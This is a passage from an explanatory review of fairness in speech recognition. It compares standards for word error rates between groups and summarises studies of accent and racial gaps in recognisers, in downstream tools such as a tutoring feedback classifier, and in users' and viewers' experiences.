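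A limit on a group's average WER can also leave the system too inaccurate for some of its members. Imagine a group of people like Nora, all with a WER of 15%, and a second group in which half have 0% and half have 30%. Both groups average 15%, but half of the second group would be better off typing.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a version of this standard, called minimum rate constraints, in which a developer sets a minimum level of performance that every group must reach instead of requiring equal results. In a demonstration on a standard set of income data, they raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to the men's rate without lowering the men's. This is easier with a classifier than with a recogniser, because a developer can lower a classifier's threshold to get more favourable decisions, but changing a threshold doesn't make a recogniser transcribe speech more accurately.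 A developer who has to meet a minimum for every accent needs better data or a better model, and has to hold the product back until then.

Sufficiency can favor a smaller benefit over a larger one. If the ceiling is a WER of 20%, a company that wants as many groups as possible under it would rather reduce one group's WER from 21% to 19% than another's from 45% to 25%, although the second change would help people far more. The priority view avoids this problem, but it always gives some reason to keep improving results for the worst-off group, even if its members would no longer notice the difference. Sufficiency explains why a company may stop.

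For dictation and subtitles, the best of these standards is probably a maximum WER for every group, with priority for the worst-served group when the company decides what to improve next. Strict equality adds little, since making one group's transcripts worse helps nobody. The case for it is much stronger where software compares people's transcripts with each other, as in scored interviews.

### Evaluation in context

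Markl and Lai argue that researchers can't judge a recogniser's bias without looking at how people use it. They propose four methods:

- Report error rates for combinations of attributes, such as language variety and gender together, because an average can hide a badly served subgroup.
- Read the errors in context, to see what kind they are and how much they disrupt the meaning.
- Use interviews, surveys and observation to learn which errors bother people in a particular task.
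- Study the social setting, including who might be harmed and why the training data left some speakers out.

Their reading of the diaries shows that errors WER counts equally can differ in how hard they are for a reader to correct. Google's recogniser often wrote a Scottish speaker's "I" as "ah", and once turned "cat" into "car". A reader would easily guess the "I", but might not guess the "cat". Errors were also more common near hesitations and repetitions, and people who seemed to be reading from notes had lower error rates. Some of the difference between speakers may therefore reflect how much they had prepared, which takes effort that WER doesn't measure.

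These methods could test the assumptions that link WER to usefulness. Interviews could establish how long corrections take and what people would do without the system, and reading the errors would show what kinds occur and how much they matter. But the work is slow, and what researchers learn from linguists transcribing diaries may not apply to doctors dictating notes. People used to poor service may also say they are satisfied with it, so a study of user experience needs error rates as well.

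Someone also has to choose the standard, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that machine-learning practitioners have the moral authority to decide what a just distribution is. They recommend that practitioners at least publish the reasons for their choices. The 25% tolerance in the Dutch study came from discussions with the broadcaster. A panel of deaf viewers might have cared more about whether they could follow the programme than about the ratio between men's and women's error rates.

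### The case for keeping WER parity

The best argument for WER parity is practical. Testing for it takes only recordings, reference transcripts and a scoring program, while measuring utility means following people as they work. Researchers can also compare the gaps between groups in two companies' recognisers, as long as both transcribe the same recordings and the text is cleaned in the same way.

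WER parity also makes unequal error rates hard to excuse, because it counts everyone's words equally. Most measures of utility depend on judgements about people's needs, and a company can choose the judgements that suit it. If it defined fairness as equal gain, it could defend a WER of 35% for Joe on the grounds that dictation saves him as much time as it saves Nora. It could also say that customers with a certain accent mostly ask for the weather and don't need accurate transcripts.

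Parity becomes dangerous when a company treats it as a target. The title of Weerts and colleagues' paper refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A large WER gap justifies investigating a recogniser, but a company can meet a requirement to close the gap by making the better-served group's transcripts worse. Adding a maximum WER for each group prevents this. With a maximum of 20% as well as the parity test, the broadcaster would have rejected the largest Whisper model, which passed on parity alone.

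A model can pass one test and fail the other. On news and political programmes, the medium model's WER was 19.9% for men and 15.7% for women. It would have met a ceiling of 20% but failed the parity test, with a ratio of 1.27. Withholding the model's subtitles would not have helped the men who spoke in the programmes, and it would have left deaf viewers without subtitles unless the broadcaster had another way to make them.

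## Tests of what the transcript is used for

Often a program uses a transcript to score or sort people, so nobody reads it from start to finish. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some companies score job candidates on transcribed interview answers, schools use voice software for oral reading tests, and clinics use tools that listen during doctors' visits. A researcher can test these uses by running the program on machine and human transcripts of the same speech, then comparing how much each group's results worsen with the machine transcripts.

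### Feedback for maths tutors

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, tested a tool that gives feedback on how tutors talk to their pupils. They describe their study as the first to link racial bias in speech recognition to bias in a program that uses the transcripts.

The tool belongs to a non-profit organisation that provides maths tutoring in low-income American school districts. Its tutors, mostly recent college graduates, teach groups of two to five pupils over a video link. Whisper transcribes each session, and a classifier then labels each thing the tutor says as one of six "talk moves", which are ways of speaking that help pupils learn, or as "none". One move is to press for reasoning ("Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?"). Another is to get pupils to respond to each other's ideas ("Do you agree with Juan that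 the answer is 7/10?"). The tool shows the tutor's coach how often the tutor used each move.

The researchers had recordings of 18 Black and 16 white tutors. To compare like with like, they fitted a model that estimated how likely it was that the speaker of an utterance was Black, given its length, its noise level and the tutor's pronouns and graduation year. They then paired utterances by Black and white tutors that had nearly the same estimate. This left 6,286 utterances from each group, about 12 hours of speech. Whisper-large-v2, the version that the tool used, did worse on the Black tutors' speech:

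| | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 48% | 39% |
| Deletions per 100 words | 13 | 10 |
| Substitutions per 100 words | 14 | 10 |
| Insertions per 100 words | 21 | 18 |
| Match error rate | 31% | 24% |

The match error rate divides the errors by the number of reference words plus insertions, so it can't exceed 100%. The researchers used it for their main significance test because Whisper's loops can inflate WER, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.009). A gap also remained on 3,042 pairs in which a Black tutor and a white tutor said the same short phrase, with a WER of 58% for the Black tutors and 52% for the white tutors. Like Koenecke and colleagues, they conclude that the recogniser had more trouble with the sound of Black speakers' speech than with their wording.

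### What the coach sees

For the next step, expert coders labelled the talk moves in 11,983 utterances, working from human transcripts. The researchers matched 7,292 of these by the same method, from 13 Black and 13 white tutors, and ran the classifier on both the human and the Whisper transcripts. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

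For each label, precision is the share of utterances given the label that should have it, and recall is the share of utterances that should have the label that were given it. The researchers averaged F1, which combines the two, over the seven labels to get the macro F1.

| | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on human transcripts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 on Whisper transcripts | 0.51 | 0.54 |
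| Utterances with a talk move, according to the coders | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| According to the classifier, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| According to the classifier, Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Switching from human to machine transcripts lowered F1 by 0.15 for the Black tutors and 0.10 for the white tutors. The share of utterances in which the coders found talk moves was 3.8 percentage points higher for the Black tutors than for the white tutors. With Whisper's transcripts the difference was 0.4 points, so a coach using the tool would not have seen the Black tutors' advantage.

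Measured against the coders' labels, the tool underestimated the rate of talk moves by about a quarter for Black tutors and 15% for white tutors, which is an outcome disparity. Someone who checked only the tool's output might have concluded that it was fair, because it found talk moves at almost the same rate in both groups.

The higher rate of talk moves among Black tutors was not statistically significant (p = 0.091), and 13 tutors per group are too few to show that Black tutors in general use more of them. The tool's effect on these tutors is much clearer, because the researchers compared its output with expert labels for the same utterances.

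It is less clear that the recogniser caused all of the classifier's bias. On Whisper's transcripts, the odds that the classifier mislabelled an utterance were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, a significant difference. On human transcripts the odds ratio was 1.31, which was not significant. Ezema and colleagues infer that the recogniser introduced the bias, but the two ratios are close, and the researchers did not test whether they differ. The Black tutors' utterances may have been somewhat harder to label even with a perfect transcript, because more of them contained a talk move and "none" is probably the easiest label to get right. The F1 scores are better evidence that the recogniser introduced bias, since they were slightly higher for Black tutors than for white tutors on human transcripts but lower on Whisper's.

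The harm from this tool is limited because only the coaches see the feedback, and they use it to help tutors improve. The researchers recommend telling coaches about the difference in accuracy and showing them how uncertain the estimates are. If an employer used the same numbers to decide which tutors to keep, tutors could lose their jobs because of the missing talk moves.

### Unequal error rates, similar results

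The researchers then tried to repair the recogniser by fine-tuning it on about 8,000 utterances from each group. They kept the labelled utterances out of the training data and used them as the test, so the starting error rates differ from those in the first table:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| WER, Black tutors | 44% | 35% |
| WER, white tutors | 32% | 28% |
| Macro F1, Black tutors | 0.51 | 0.58 |
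| Macro F1, white tutors | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Odds of a mislabelled utterance, Black relative to white tutors | 1.50 (p = 0.013) | 1.39 (p = 0.053) |

After fine-tuning, WER was still 7 points higher for the Black tutors than for the white tutors, but the classifier now had a higher macro F1 for the Black tutors. Equal WER was therefore not necessary for equal or better results in this task, at least by one reasonable measure.

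Classifier accuracy also did not rise by a fixed amount for each point that WER fell. The white tutors' WER fell by 4 points, but their F1 did not change. The Black tutors' transcripts had a higher WER after fine-tuning than the white tutors' transcripts had before it (35% against 32%), yet the classifier's F1 was higher on them (0.58 against 0.54).

One explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that some errors affect the classifier much more than others. Fine-tuning mostly removed deletions and insertions, and a deletion can erase a talk move. If Whisper drops "do you agree with Juan" from the question above, the rest looks like part of an ordinary statement, whereas the question is still recognisable if Whisper only gets the fraction wrong.

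The odds ratio points the other way from F1, so it would be wrong to conclude that the remaining WER gap is harmless. If the classifier mislabelled 15% of the white tutors' utterances, an odds ratio of 1.39 would mean that it mislabelled about 20% of the Black tutors'. The p-value of 0.053 just misses the usual threshold for significance, but this does not show that the groups are equal.

F1 and the odds ratio can disagree because they weight the utterances differently. The odds ratio counts every utterance once, and about three quarters of them have no talk move. Macro F1 gives each of the seven labels the same weight, however rare. The label for getting pupils to relate to each other's ideas applies to about 0.5% of the labelled utterances, or roughly 18 per group in the matched set. If the classifier finds 6 of the 18 and wrongly gives this label to 4 other utterances, F1 for the label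 is 0.43. If it finds 10 with the same 4 mistakes, F1 is 0.63, and the macro average rises by almost 0.03. A few utterances could therefore explain most of the Black tutors' lead of 0.04 in macro F1.

The experiment's training data could include other utterances by the same tutors, so part of the improvement may come from Whisper adapting to their voices, and a newly hired tutor might benefit less. The paper also does not report how many talk moves the classifier found after fine-tuning, which is the number coaches see, so readers cannot tell whether the Black tutors' advantage came back.

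The researchers also tried leaving Whisper unchanged and training the classifier on both human and machine transcripts, to help it cope with recognition errors. On Whisper's transcripts, the Black tutors' F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.52 and the white tutors' fell from 0.54 to 0.51. This closed the gap mostly by levelling down, since three quarters of the change was a loss for the white tutors. The researchers prefer fine-tuning Whisper.

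### Exact values

A classifier can often label a sentence correctly when a few of its words are wrong, but software that dials a phone number or opens a file needs every character to be correct. Voice Code Bench, the test on workplace recordings that Zhong and Bezzam announced on 2 December 2026, tests transcripts for the second kind of use.

Whisper-large-v3 lost about 188 of the 1,482 exact values in the recordings and Parakeet lost about 314, although both had a word error rate near 10%. The difference grows if a task needs several values at once. The recordings contain about five values each, so if the losses were independent, Whisper would get all five right in about half of the recordings and Parakeet in about 30%.

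The scoring is also more lenient than some software would be. The scorer, a language model called Qwen3.8-27B, gives credit for a value that can be recovered from the transcript, such as a command-line flag spelled out in words. A person could use that transcript, but a program that copies its text directly into a command could not.

Because both models transcribed the same recordings, the comparison proves that models with a WER of 10% can differ a lot in how many important words they get right. The benchmark doesn't show whether a single model's errors also fall on different kinds of words for speakers with different accents. That is plausible, since a recogniser has probably seen fewer of the surnames and place names that some communities use. To test it, researchers would need speakers from each group to say comparable values to the same model. The closest existing evidence is the comparison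 of errors on names in the home-care study, which was too small to settle the matter.

### Thresholds

A transcript stops being useful for a task when its errors exceed some threshold, and tasks that need exact values are the extreme case. Transcripts for two groups with equal WERs can stay within a threshold at very different rates. Suppose that speakers in each group give 100 instructions of ten words, and the recogniser makes 100 errors per group, a WER of 10% for both. For group A it gets one word wrong in every instruction, while for group B it gets every word wrong in ten instructions and makes no errors in the other 90.

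| What the task needs | Group A, usable instructions | Group B, usable instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Every word right | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| At least half of the words right | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Which group is better served depends on the task. A device that needs the exact wording would be useless to group A. A secretary who can guess a missing word would have no trouble with group A's instructions but would have to call back ten people in group B.

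A threshold can change the size of a real gap. In the tutoring study, the Black tutors' WER was about 1.2 times the white tutors', but the odds that an utterance contained at least one error were 1.87 times as high for the Black tutors. Koenecke and colleagues' cut-off for unusable snippets, a WER of 50%, widened the racial gap far more.

A cut-off of 50% is a judgement, and the right figure depends on the use. Researchers could estimate it by making versions of a transcript with different numbers of errors and testing how well people answer questions about the content. For dictation, they could compare the time people take to correct each version with the time they take to type the text from scratch. They would need separate tests for different kinds of people because, as with Nora and Joe, an error rate that makes dictation useless to one person may be acceptable to another.

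### Spoken questions by accent

Some newer systems produce no transcript to score. An audio language model, for example, takes in a spoken question and generates an answer directly. For these systems, auditors have to compare the answers between demographic groups.

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* does so for two commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, using the synthetic voices described earlier. Each of the 120 texts comes with a comprehension question. The researchers played every text in 24 voices and four speaking styles, 11,520 trials per model, and checked the answers automatically:

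| Accent | gpt-realtime-2, correct answers | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The accents ranked in the same order of accuracy for both models, and both gave about 1.9 times as many wrong answers to the Mandarin-accented voices as to the General American ones. Accuracy also differed between age bands, by 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's.

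These results can't show whether the models misrecognised the words or recognised them correctly but handled them differently between groups. If recognition errors explain the whole gap, it is an ordinary recognition gap in a system that doesn't output its transcript. Asking each model to transcribe the same clips would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also measured how much a model's response changes when only the voice changes, divided by how much it changes when the text changes. A model that responded only to the words would score 0. OpenAI's model scored 0.23 and Google's scored 0.19. The measure counts changes in the pitch, loudness and speed of the spoken reply, so some of them may be harmless, such as a slower answer to an older-sounding voice.

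All the voices came from one Google synthesiser, which may render some accents less clearly than others. OpenAI's model also had a gap, so the result isn't limited to Google's model being tested on Google's voices, but some accents may still have been unclear. Synthetic speech may also be easier for models than real speech. Siegel, writing for the data company Scale AI, reports that some models did up to 21.5% worse on recordings of real people than on synthetic speech, although the best Gemini models did slightly better on the real recordings.

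Other tests found much smaller differences. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* put spoken multiple-choice questions to nine models and found them relatively robust to accent and gender. In its English results for one model, accuracy ranged only from 78.8% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices of both genders. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points. These results can be reconciled with those of the first audit, where Indian voices were also only 2 or 3 points behind American ones. The largest gaps in that audit were for Spanish and Mandarin accents, which this set of English voices did not include.

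### Identical words, different scores

A comprehension test has right answers, so bias shows up as lower accuracy. When a model rates a speaker, the rating itself can be biased. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, November 2026), a report for the news site GeekWire, describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, although all of them read the same script.

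If everyone reads the same words, accurate transcripts of their speech are identical. Every group would have a WER of 0%, and a program that scored only the text would have no basis for scoring one accent below another. Any difference in scores must come from the sound, whether that is the accent, the delivery or the recording. Scores could therefore differ between groups even if their WERs were equal.

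Whether such a difference is unfair depends on what the score is for. A pronunciation test is supposed to grade how the speaker sounds. An interviewer who wants to know how a candidate would handle an angry customer should give the same answer the same mark in any accent. By Swinton's definition, a difference in interview marks between accents is predictive bias if the candidates would do the job equally well.

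Gender can have a similar effect. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, collected 1,370 recordings, some real and some synthetic, in which a man and a woman with similar accents said the same thing. They played each recording to eight audio models and asked the models to choose between two descriptions of the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. Three of the models showed no significant bias.

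For comparison, Holtermann and colleagues gave the models the same words as text, with a typically male or female name attached. Gemini's odds ratio was about 1.3 in this test, so the voice had a stronger effect than the name. Models that were better at telling men's voices from women's were also more biased. Shifting the pitch of the recordings changed the strength of the stereotypes, which is good evidence that the models were responding to the voice.

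The researchers acknowledge that the test is artificial. People rarely ask an assistant to guess their job from a few seconds of small talk, and forcing a choice between two stereotypes may produce bias that an ordinary conversation would not. But software that profiles job applicants or callers does something similar.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) used real recordings to measure how much models' answers shifted with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 speakers, the average shift was 8.25 on the paper's scale when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. A developer who tested only candidate reviews might therefore approve a model whose advice varies a lot with accent. The models' ranking from least to most biased was similar on a second set of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76.

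*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared how helpful speech models' replies were to speakers with different accents, using a language model to rate the replies. For one model, LFM2-Audio, the average rating was 0.59 points higher for southern British voices than for Eastern European ones. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies overall, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points.

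A second test weakens this evidence. The language model picked the best and worst replies from groups of them, and its choices did not differ significantly between any accent and mainstream US English. The replies were also similarly respectful, with 88% of comparisons ending in a tie. If there is a bias, it is in how useful the advice is, and a user who sees only their own reply is unlikely to notice it.

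### Keeping or skipping the transcript

A system that transcribes speech and passes only the text to a language model prevents the model from reacting to the speaker's voice, but it also passes on every recognition error, as the tutoring tool did. Developers who remove the transcript may stop passing on those errors but allow the model to react to the voice.

*NaijaS2ST* (2026), a test of speech translation for Nigerian languages, compared English speech in Nigerian and British accents. The best systems that transcribed first generally translated the British-accented speech better, except into Yoruba, where they did better with the Nigerian accent. Models that skipped the transcript and worked directly from the sound were much less affected by accent. However, direct models had lower overall quality, at least when Siegel compared them, because systems that transcribed first could use stronger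 language models to produce the answer.

If a system uses a transcript, an auditor can follow the tutoring study and check whether replacing the machine's transcript with a human one helps one group more than another. For a direct system, the auditor has to play the same words in different voices and compare the outputs. An employer who buys interview-scoring software needs to know which kind it is, because equal word error rates are relevant evidence about the first kind but almost none about the second.

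## What speakers and readers experience

Researchers have used diaries, surveys and experiments to study what speakers do to get a recogniser to transcribe them correctly, and how readers judge a speaker when the transcript is wrong.

### A two-week diary

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology, chosen from 1,865 people who completed a screening survey, to report on it for two weeks. The researchers worked at Stanford University, Google and dScout, a company whose phone app collects videos and answers from participants. Over five days, participants reported at least three uses of voice technology as they happened. They also described a bad experience, re-enacted it on video and did an assigned task, such as dictating an email to a colleague.

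Of the 30 participants, 28 had changed the way they talked to get a better result. The researchers also asked what people felt when the technology made errors, and what they felt about having to change their speech:

| Feeling | About the errors | About changing their speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 23 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Bothered | 17 | 20 |
| Disappointed | 16 | 12 |
| Angry | 15 | 10 |

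Ten people also felt anxious about errors, and five felt self-conscious about changing their speech. One woman who had reread and corrected a dictated text wrote, "I might as well have typed it out myself".

Most participants blamed the technology for the errors, and five blamed the way they had spoken. Of the 28 who had changed their speech, 15 agreed that they had to do so because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, and 9 disagreed. The paper's discussion suggests that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system, but only six participants said that their race had come to mind when errors occurred.

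The figure of 28 in 30 isn't a reliable estimate for African American users in general. To join the study, people had to report errors and believe that the errors came from the way they speak, and such people are the most likely to have tried speaking differently. The figure also includes anyone who had ever done so, even once. The study had no participants from other groups, so it can't show that African American users adapt more than others do. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that problems such as calling the wrong contact might be just as common for other speakers. The diaries are better evidence of what an error is like for the user, because people reported errors soon after they happened.

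### A survey in four communities

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed a larger and more varied group between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and analysed the answers of 215 who fitted the target groups and had nearly completed the questionnaire. Most participants in Atlanta were Black. Those on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana were Black or French Creole, those in Miami Beach were mainly Caribbean and Hispanic, and those in Tucson were mainly Native American. People answered the same questions in an interview or online:

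| Share who chose each answer | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology ignores my cultural or racial background | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% | 53% |
| Speaking clearly enough takes too much physical effort | 28% | 38% | 40% | 60% | 37% |
| I feel self-conscious about how I speak | 17% | 36% | 26% | 44% | 27% |
| I repeat what I said | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
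| I slow down | not asked | 69% | 72% | 76% | 71% |
| I imitate the voice assistant | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% | 27% |
| I just stop using it | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% | 50% |

The survey included no speakers of mainstream American English, so it can't show how much more effort these groups make than those speakers do. Anyone might repeat a command or speak more slowly in a noisy car. Imitating the assistant or switching dialect is probably more specific to these groups. In Atlanta, 58% of respondents said they changed the way they spoke or code-switched, meaning they moved into another variety of English.

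Differences between the sites are also hard to interpret. Participants in Atlanta answered an earlier questionnaire that listed more challenges, so they may have chosen the ones in the table less often. The researchers recruited the 25 people in Tucson through a Yaqui cultural centre and a Native American student centre, so they may not resemble Native American users elsewhere.

Some of those who chose "I just stop using it", the last row, probably meant that they give up on that attempt or on one device. Liang and Wassink describe the row as complete discontinuation of speech recognition, but the question was what people do to deal with a problem, and everyone in the sample had reported using voice technology regularly. A separate question covered devices that people had abandoned, but the paper doesn't include a count of the answers.

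The paper also contrasts poor experiences with high expectations, citing the 81% of participants who expected the technology to understand them at least 75% of the time. The researchers assume that "expect" means "demand", but it can also mean "predict". Someone who predicts that a device will understand three attempts in four may be reporting that it fails one time in four.

The open answers give a clearer idea of the emotional harm. A Gulf Coast participant described using a "white voice" to get a quick response from Siri. Someone in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". A Navajo speaker in Tucson said that the technology was not made for people like them, yet they always assumed that a failure was their own fault. The paper doesn't count how many participants felt this way, so these answers don't show how common such feelings are.

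Liang and Wassink report that Gulf Coast participants blamed themselves the most and were also the most likely to accept the errors and keep using the technology. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that a product works well for a group, since some people may keep using it because they think the errors are their own fault.

### How people talk to machines

Measurements of speech are consistent with people's reports that they change how they talk. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn and Mengesha (2024) compared how speakers of African American English talked when they imagined addressing a voice assistant, a stranger, or a close friend or relative. They spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when they imagined addressing the assistant.

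How much speakers changed their speech did not depend on how often they reported recognition errors. One explanation is that people have a special way of talking to machines, regardless of their experience with them. Another is that some people have few errors because they adapt so well, which would hide any link between errors and adaptation. People may also speak differently to an imagined assistant than to a real one that has just misrecognized their speech. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which people lengthened their vowels after a recognition error, and lengthening vowels is not a feature of any one regional dialect. Some adaptation is therefore probably common to all speakers, so a fair comparison would measure how much more one group adapts than another.

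Users can also adapt by limiting what they ask for. Keele University's *Tech companies must ensure that AI assistants can understand more accents* describes interviews with users of voice assistants in India. Some were frustrated that the assistants could not understand them, and people used them differently depending on their accent. If one group sticks to short requests that usually work, its word error rate will be lower than if it used the product as freely as others do.

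### Error rates among the people who remain

When people adapt or give up, the WER among the remaining users understates how badly the system serves their group. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups try a voice assistant, and that everyone says the same number of words. Everyone in group A has a WER of 8%. In group B, 60 people have a WER of 8% and the other 40 have 30%. Then 30 of those 40 give up, and the remaining 10 learn to speak slowly and carefully, which lowers their WER to 15%:

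| | Users in group B | WER, group A | WER, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks in their usual way | 100 | 8% | 16.8% | 2.1 |
| 30 people have given up | 70 | 8% | 11.1% | 1.4 |
| 10 others have changed how they speak | 70 | 8% | 9.0% | 1.1 |

The recogniser is the same in every row. By the last row it would pass the parity test for Dutch subtitles, which allows a ratio of up to 1.25, although 30 people have lost the service and 10 work harder to use it.

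Amazon's audit of Alexa may have this problem because its recordings came from people who still used the assistant and spoke to it in ways they had found to work. Koenecke and colleagues' interviews largely avoid it, since their speakers were talking to a person and nobody left the sample because of recognition errors. But error rates from such interviews may overestimate those of current users, because people often speak more carefully to a device. An auditor could measure the effect of adaptation by recording the same people making the same request to a friend and to a device, then comparing the error rates.

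Research on Appalachian English suggests that speaking carefully does not prevent all the recognition errors associated with an accent. For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), researchers recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and a standard passage aloud, then processed the recordings with DARLA, a Dartmouth College program that linguists use to analyse vowels. DARLA misidentified more of the Tennessee speakers' vowels than of the Pennsylvania speakers'. The researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors on the Tennessee speakers to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of pronunciation changes that can make "ride" sound like "rod" to outsiders.

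People usually speak more carefully when they read aloud, yet the vowel shift still accounted for half of the errors. Most participants in Liang and Wassink's survey reported slowing down and speaking louder, but neither in itself replaces one vowel with another. The error rate among people who have adapted their speech is therefore likely to reflect part of the burden, though not the effort of adapting. The evidence from reading aloud is indirect, because the readers were not trying to make a machine understand them.

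The size of the dialect gap in these tests is weak evidence about current products. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* reports that DARLA had a WER of 59.5% on Southern English and 47.2% on the Midland English spoken further north. Both are far above the rates of recent recognisers on read speech. The vowel analysis is more useful for showing which features of an accent are likely to cause recognition errors.

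### When the same errors hurt one group more

Even without adaptation, an error can harm one person more than another. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues on Black and white users of voice assistants. When the assistant made many errors, Black participants reported lower self-esteem, less positive feelings and a worse opinion of the technology, but white participants did not.

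An experiment in which both groups use an error-prone assistant tests whether equal error rates mean equal usefulness more directly than a survey of one group does. If the errors lower only one group's self-esteem, the assistant is worth less to that group at the same word error rate. One possible reason for such a difference is that people who are often misunderstood because of how they speak take an error as another instance of it. If so, the extra harm might fade once the technology had worked equally well for everyone for some time. Such an experiment measures feelings soon after the errors, so it can't show how long those feelings last.

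Errors on names may be especially hurtful. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* reports that Wenzel and her colleague Kaufman call the misrecognition of non-Anglo names "a persistent harm". A Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's study said that Siri called the wrong person when asked for contacts whose names had Black cultural roots.

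Wenzel and Kaufman suggest adding more names to the systems. They are also looking for ways for an assistant to briefly affirm the user's values, since psychologists have found that this can protect people whose identity is under threat. If such affirmations worked, a product could become less harmful to a group without any change in its error rate.

### How subtitle errors affect the speaker's reputation

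Captions and subtitles show recognition errors to viewers. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested whether these errors change what viewers think of the speaker. They took one-minute clips from four talks in India in which young men described starting a business. They used an AI voice service to make two versions of each clip, one with an Indian accent and one with an American accent, while keeping the speaker's face, gestures and words the same.

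The researchers recruited 250 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They dropped 19 who failed attention checks, 17 who guessed the purpose of the study and 7 who could not see one of the videos, which left 207. Each person heard only one of the accents and watched two clips, one with accurate subtitles and one with errors. The faulty subtitles were real output from Google Meet, which had the highest error rate of the seven services the researchers tried. Their WERs ranged from 21% to 39%, averaging 32%. In one, "I left my corporate job" became "I met my pocket job".

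After each clip, viewers rated how clear and knowledgeable the speaker seemed, and how clear and genuine the content was. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Subtitles with errors | Accurate subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.48 | 3.98 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.43 | 3.88 |
| Content, Indian accent | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Content, American accent | 3.80 | 4.26 |

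In the researchers' regression, accurate subtitles raised the speaker's rating by 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61) and the content's rating by 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49). The reported figure of 3.98 is probably a misprint, since the regression implies 3.93. Viewers thought a speaker with faulty subtitles articulated less clearly, although the sound was the same and viewers needed it on to pass the attention checks.

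Neither the accent nor its interaction with errors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings. This is weak evidence that viewers judge the accents alike, because the American version barely sounded American. In a pre-test, listeners rated the voices from 0 (not American) to 100 (American), and the Indian-accented version averaged 18 and the American one 27. Bad subtitles could also lower the speaker's rating considerably more for one accent than for the other, since the confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.24 to 0.24.

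The finding that errors lower ratings is much stronger, so a group with a higher WER can also end up with a worse reputation. If the penalty grew in proportion to the errors, speakers with 10 more errors per 100 words would lose about 0.14 points. But the researchers compared only perfect subtitles with very bad ones, so the penalty for a small gap is unknown and could be almost nothing if viewers overlook occasional mistakes.

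Kadoma and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their viewers were American crowd workers, who may not share the views of the wider public, and all the speakers were South Asian men. Each viewer heard only one accent, which kept viewers from guessing the study's purpose but made a small accent effect harder to detect. The researchers did not ask whether viewers blamed the speaker or the software. A notice that a machine wrote the subtitles might help a lot if viewers were blaming the speaker, but would help little if they mostly found the subtitles tiring to read.

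In contrast, Kadoma and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that subtitle errors did not affect how viewers saw the speaker or the content. But that experiment used different speakers for the native and non-native accents, so differences in their appearance and manner could have obscured the effect of the subtitles.

Kim and colleagues also found that viewers judged equally accurate subtitles to be more helpful when the speaker had a non-standard accent. The same transcript helps a viewer more when they find the accent hard to follow. Equal WERs can therefore hide differences in how useful transcripts are to readers as well as to speakers, and viewers may most need subtitles for the accents that recognisers transcribe worst.

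### From errors to lost opportunities

The incidents people describe in these studies are mostly everyday ones. One diary participant reported that Siri had called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. Another reported that a dictated message had meant the opposite of what its author intended and wasted a lot of someone else's time. Such errors could do serious harm in a medical or legal setting, but neither participant describes losing a job or a benefit.

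Kadoma and colleagues argue that subtitle errors could affect hiring. Some employers ask applicants to record answers to set questions, which a manager later watches with automatic subtitles. Earlier research found that speech recognisers made more errors in such interviews for people with non-standard accents, and the subtitle experiment found that errors lower a speaker's rating. It is reasonable to infer that some applicants get lower marks because of these errors. But the viewers in the experiment were not choosing whom to hire, and a manager who has an applicant's CV and several answers to judge may give less weight to bad subtitles.

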